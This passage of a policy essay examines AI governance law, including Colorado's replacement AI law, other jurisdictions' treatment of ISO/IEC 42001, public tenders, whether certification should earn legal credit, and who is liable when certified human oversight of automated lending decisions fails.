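Colorado's replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated technology that makes or materially influences important decisions about people. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that companies will no longer have to carry out impact assessments. Instead, they will have to tell people about the technology, explain adverse outcomes, let people correct their data and offer "meaningful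 human review", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026).

The new law deregulates governance paperwork, as most commentary says, but its effect on oversight is more mixed. It shifts the emphasis from how a company manages its AI to what happens to the person it has turned down. A review by an officer who can't change the outcome would be hard to call meaningful, so the weaker law may pose a greater risk to Lender B than having to prove its defence under the stronger one. Much will depend on how strictly the attorney general interprets "meaningful".

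### Other laws and public tenders

Other governments have mostly referred to ISO/IEC 42001 as a source of good practice, or have given credit for following recognised frameworks in general. Texas's AI law, as passed in 2025, protects a company that discovers a violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The law doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, though a company could argue that the standard qualifies.

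Singapore has mapped its AI Verify testing framework to ISO/IEC 42001, which helps companies reuse their work but gives them no legal protection. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires public bodies that use high-impact AI to give priority to verified or certified products. It doesn't single out ISO/IEC 42001, and it separately requires companies to arrange human supervision of such systems. Australia's 2024 voluntary AI safety standard drew on ISO/IEC 42001 but made human control one of its ten guardrails instead of leaving it to each organisation's risk assessment.

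Public tenders may matter more than any of these laws. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a public body that asks bidders for quality-assurance certificates must refer to systems based on European standards and certified by accredited bodies. It must also accept equivalent certificates from other member states and, in some circumstances, other proof. The adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, changed nothing under the AI Act, but public bodies can probably name the standard in tenders more comfortably than they could in 2025.

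Suppose a city wants a lender to run a loan scheme for small shops. It requires bidders to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and then chooses on price. Lenders A and B both qualify, but Lender B spends less on its reviews, so it can bid lower and will probably win. The requirement has kept out some badly organised lenders, but it has also let the city stop considering oversight when it chooses between those that qualify.

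The city could avoid this by putting oversight in the contract. It could require that officers be able to reverse any recommended refusal and that the lender report the results of a planted-error test every quarter. If Lender B still bid, it would have to include the cost of proper reviews in its price. The city could also end the contract over a poor result, which it can't easily do if it required only a certificate and that certificate is still valid.

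### Should the law give credit for a certificate?

Supporters of legal credit argue that it rewards effort. Without it, a company has less reason to pay for good AI management and may even avoid looking for mistakes, because a record of known failures could be used against it in court. Colorado's defence dealt with this sensibly by protecting companies that looked for violations and fixed them. A defence based on the certificate alone would reward Lender B's effort as much as Lender A's.

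Legal credit could also save regulators time. In the invented example from the start, oversight is ineffective at 30 of the 75 certified lenders and 20 of the 25 others. Although certification is a fairly weak signal, a regulator could use it to find substantially more lenders with ineffective oversight. If it inspected 20 lenders, it would expect to find 10 such lenders by choosing at random and 16 by choosing only uncertified ones.

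If the regulator exempted certified lenders altogether, it would never inspect 30 of the 50 lenders whose oversight doesn't work. If it inspected 15 uncertified lenders and 5 certified ones, it would expect to find 14 cases instead of 16, which seems a small loss, and no lender could be sure of avoiding inspection. The gain from focusing on uncertified lenders would shrink, though, if lenders with poor oversight got certified to avoid inspections.

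A clear list of requirements helps a company that can't afford a legal department, but the cost of an audit weakens the argument about small firms, because they pay more per employee. On Sensiba's figures for companies that only use AI, a company of ten needs 3.5 auditor days and a company of 150 needs 9, so the smaller one buys almost six times as much audit time per person. Credit for following a standard would suit small firms better than credit for a certificate.

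Against all this stands the worry that a certificate could shield a company whose oversight fails. How serious this is depends on how much protection the law gives. Suppose a lender faces a 10% chance of a €1 million fine over wrongful refusals, an expected cost of €100,000. Effective oversight would cost €60,000 and remove the risk. A certificate would cost €30,000 and leave the reviews as they are. (All the figures are invented.)

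| What the certificate does in law | Gain from the certificate alone | Gain from effective oversight alone |
|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | €70,000 | €40,000 |
| Fine reduced by 20% | –€10,000 | €40,000 |
| Nothing | –€30,000 | €40,000 |

With a complete defence, the lender does best to buy the certificate and leave its reviews unchanged. A 20% reduction doesn't cover the certificate's cost, and the lender is better off fixing its oversight. A modest reduction may still make the certificate worth buying for a lender that also wants it for its customers.

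Those who favour giving credit for certification can fairly reply that no legislature has offered the complete defence in the table, and that Colorado's defence was narrower. The objection is still a good reason to keep any future defence narrow. Credit for ISO/IEC 42001 certification would be much easier to justify if the company also had to show that it had tested its oversight and acted on the results.

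### Who is liable when certified oversight fails

The certified organisation normally remains liable. ISO/IEC 17021-1 makes the organisation responsible for conforming to the standard it is certified against and consistently achieving the intended results, and makes the certification body responsible for basing its decision on enough objective evidence. If Lender A wrongly refused an applicant, the applicant would therefore bring any claim against the lender, usually under the law on discrimination, consumer credit or data protection. The certificate might help the lender show that it took care, but Capita and 23andMe were fined despite their security certificates.

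Once the high-risk duties apply, the AI Act will allow fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches by providers and deployers (smaller companies face the lower of the two). Authorities have to consider the technical and organisational measures a company took, so a well-run management system could reduce a fine. But they do not have to treat the certificate as proof that the system is well run.

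The supplier is liable for its own part. If the scoring system's override doesn't work, the supplier may have breached Article 14 and its contract with the lender. If the lender switched off a working override, the supplier has a strong defence to both claims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so a refused loan would not normally qualify.

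Claims against the auditor are harder to win. The PIP litigation shows that a product auditor can be liable to people it never dealt with, but EU law had given that auditor a role in protecting patients. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has no such role under the AI Act, so an applicant would first have to persuade a court that the auditor owed her a duty. A customer who relied on the certificate might have a somewhat better claim, particularly if the auditor knew how the customer would use it.

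Either of them would also have to show that the auditor did the job badly and that a competent audit would have made a difference. An auditor who ignored a month without reviews at Lender A might have trouble defending the certificate, but Lender B's auditor could point out that the lender met the standard.
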